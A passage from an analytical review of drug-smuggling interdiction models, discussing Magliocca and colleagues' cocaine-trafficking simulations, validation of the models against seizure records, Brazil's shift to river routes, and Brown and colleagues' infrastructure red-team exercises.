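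4. The transport groups update their estimates of the risk. An organisation that has lost more than it will tolerate opens new places, and one that has lost less drops its riskiest places to save on middlemen.

A transport group estimates the risk on a link from its own experience. If it has seen seizures in $m$ of $n$ months, the baseline estimate is

$$\frac{m+2}{n+2.5}.$$

Traffickers therefore estimate the risk on a link with no history at 80%. The estimate falls to 16% after ten quiet months, or to 24% after ten months with one seizure. The smugglers in the detector models, by contrast, know the chance of detection at every crossing from the start. In Magliocca and colleagues' model, traffickers also give too much weight to a very large possible profit, so they sometimes take risks that a careful planner would avoid.

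#### How well the simulation fits

The simulation reproduced the southward spread of trafficking from Guatemala and Honduras. Long direct routes to the north are the most profitable because they involve few middlemen, but they are the easiest to intercept. As losses on these routes rose, the simulated traffickers switched to shorter hops further south, and the first shipments passed through Panama between 2006 and 2008.

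Magliocca and colleagues compared simulated and recorded flows in eight areas and found a statistically significant positive correlation in five. The simulated volumes were broadly realistic everywhere except in Petén, in northern Guatemala. However, at least three of the five areas were also used to set the model's parameters, so the match there is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

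They also ran a version without the two organisations, in which each transport group considered only its own profits. In every area except Petén, the simulated cocaine flows were too small or came too late. In Petén they were far too large. No simulated cocaine reached remote areas such as Gracias a Dios in Honduras, because no local group had a reason to pay for a longer and safer route. This supports the interdiction models' assumption that a single planner looks at the whole network. It doesn't show whether that planner is perfect, because neither version had traffickers who chose the best routes with full information. A standard interdiction model might have fitted the records as well or better.

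Magliocca and colleagues conclude that trafficking is so widespread because of interdiction. The area that smugglers use on their way to the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017, which fits this explanation. But the model's rules make the simulated traffickers move when they lose too much. The records can be used to test where and when the simulated traffickers move, but they are a weaker test of whether interdiction caused the spread, since there is no comparable region without interdiction.

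Magliocca and colleagues generated the simulation's links at random, so these should also be treated with caution. Gupta and colleagues started from this network when they looked for one plan that would work on many possible maps.

#### Kilograms and dollars

When Magliocca and colleagues let the police watch more links, the police seized more cocaine, but the total value of the seizures did not rise significantly above the baseline. The number of places that handled cocaine did not fall.

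Price explains part of this. In the model, a kilogram costs $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 for every kilometre it travels north, so after 1,000 kilometres it is worth $8,960. Traffickers can therefore afford to lose a large shipment near the start of the route more easily than a small one near the end. The simulated police try to seize as many kilograms as possible, while the traffickers try to protect their profits. The game is not zero-sum, because both sides can do well by their own measure in the same month, but a flow model that counts only kilograms would treat such a month simply as a success for the police.

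In *Coupling agent-based simulation and spatial optimization models*, Magliocca, Price and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated police with an optimisation program. Each month, the program places teams where they should intercept the most cocaine, within legal limits on where each team may operate. The traffickers still learn from experience. Magliocca and colleagues rejected a Stackelberg model, in which both sides optimise, because police forces have stated goals and known constraints, whereas traffickers are flexible and hide what they have.

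Magliocca and colleagues ran their model 30 times for each of 24 combinations of police teams. Every combination had sixteen teams on land, with up to six more in the eastern Pacific and up to four more in the Caribbean. With more teams, the police made more seizures and captured more cocaine, but the total value seized and the number of routes in use did not change significantly. The traffickers sent smaller loads over shorter distances and spread them over more places.

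These results come only from simulations. Magliocca and colleagues say nobody can currently validate the combined model, because that would require detailed records of where both the traffickers and the police were. They also say the differences between its scenarios have only qualitative meaning. They point out that the model allows connections between all trafficking places, which probably makes its traffickers adapt more easily than real ones. All the cocaine in the model goes to Mexico, although some real shipments leave Central American ports for Europe.

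Price and colleagues (2022), who developed the placement program, say that counterdrug agencies don't use the existing interdiction models to make decisions because the models misrepresent what the agencies want and what they are allowed to do. This limits what we can learn about the models from police records, since the forces that made the recorded seizures placed their ships and aircraft by other methods.

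### Other evidence from smugglers

A policy change in Brazil gives more direct evidence that traffickers respond to interdiction. Pereira, Pucci and Soares (2024) found in *Landing on Water* that cocaine traffickers moved from air routes to rivers after Brazil began to force down or shoot down suspicious aircraft. This supports the basic assumption of the smuggling models, that the evader notices the interdictor's move and looks for a way around it. It also shows how a model can go wrong by leaving out routes. A model of the Amazon that included only flights would have predicted that the policy would stop cocaine that traffickers instead moved by boat.

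The standard model assumes that the analyst knows what makes a route attractive to a smuggler. A paper on wildlife trafficking in a volume edited by Cire instead estimates this from data. Its model assigns a probability to each commercial flight out of an airport, based on features such as the presence of criminal groups and markets, and then finds the most likely path to the destination. The model is fitted to get the whole itinerary right, rather than each flight separately. The predicted itineraries agreed with seizures held out for testing.

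That is a better test than checking a model against the data used to fit it, and it suggests that shortest-path models can describe real smugglers once the lengths reflect what smugglers care about. But the records contain only the planned itineraries of smugglers who were caught. If the most careful smugglers use different flights, the model will reflect the habits of the less careful ones, and inspectors who rely on it may go to the wrong airports.

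Analysts can rely less on seizure locations by using other data, such as the drug's price and purity. Researchers used these measures, taken from seizures and undercover purchases, to map cocaine flows inside the United States. They found a more extensive network than earlier accounts had described, with several possible entry points along the Canadian border. A model that assumed all the cocaine came from the south would have left out those entry points.

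### What the red teams tested

No comparable record exists in Brown and colleagues' work on infrastructure. Their evidence comes from red teams, groups that play the enemy in an exercise. By 2006 they had about 70 case studies from such teams at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where they taught. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers set up an imaginary but realistic scenario.
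2. A team of military officers who were studying at the school collected data on the system from public sources only.
3. The researchers advised the team on how to build and solve a suitable attacker-defender model.
4. The researchers helped the team analyse the results.

The exercises are good evidence about what an attacker could know. They also show that a small group can build a detailed model from public data, at least with expert help.

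In the exercises, the officers solved the researchers' own kind of model with the researchers' guidance, so their attacks were bound to resemble those of the model's attacker. The exercises are therefore not evidence about which targets a real group would choose. To test behaviour, researchers could give a team the same data without the optimisation software, ask it to choose targets, and compare the resulting damage with the worst possible. Repeating this with many teams would give a rough estimate of $k$.

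In their case studies, Brown and colleagues report that attackers could sometimes do more damage than the researchers had expected, and sometimes less. The worst attack didn't always include the components that looked most important when considered one at a time. If these results surprised people who had spent years on the models, a group planning without the software would probably miss some of the worst attacks too.
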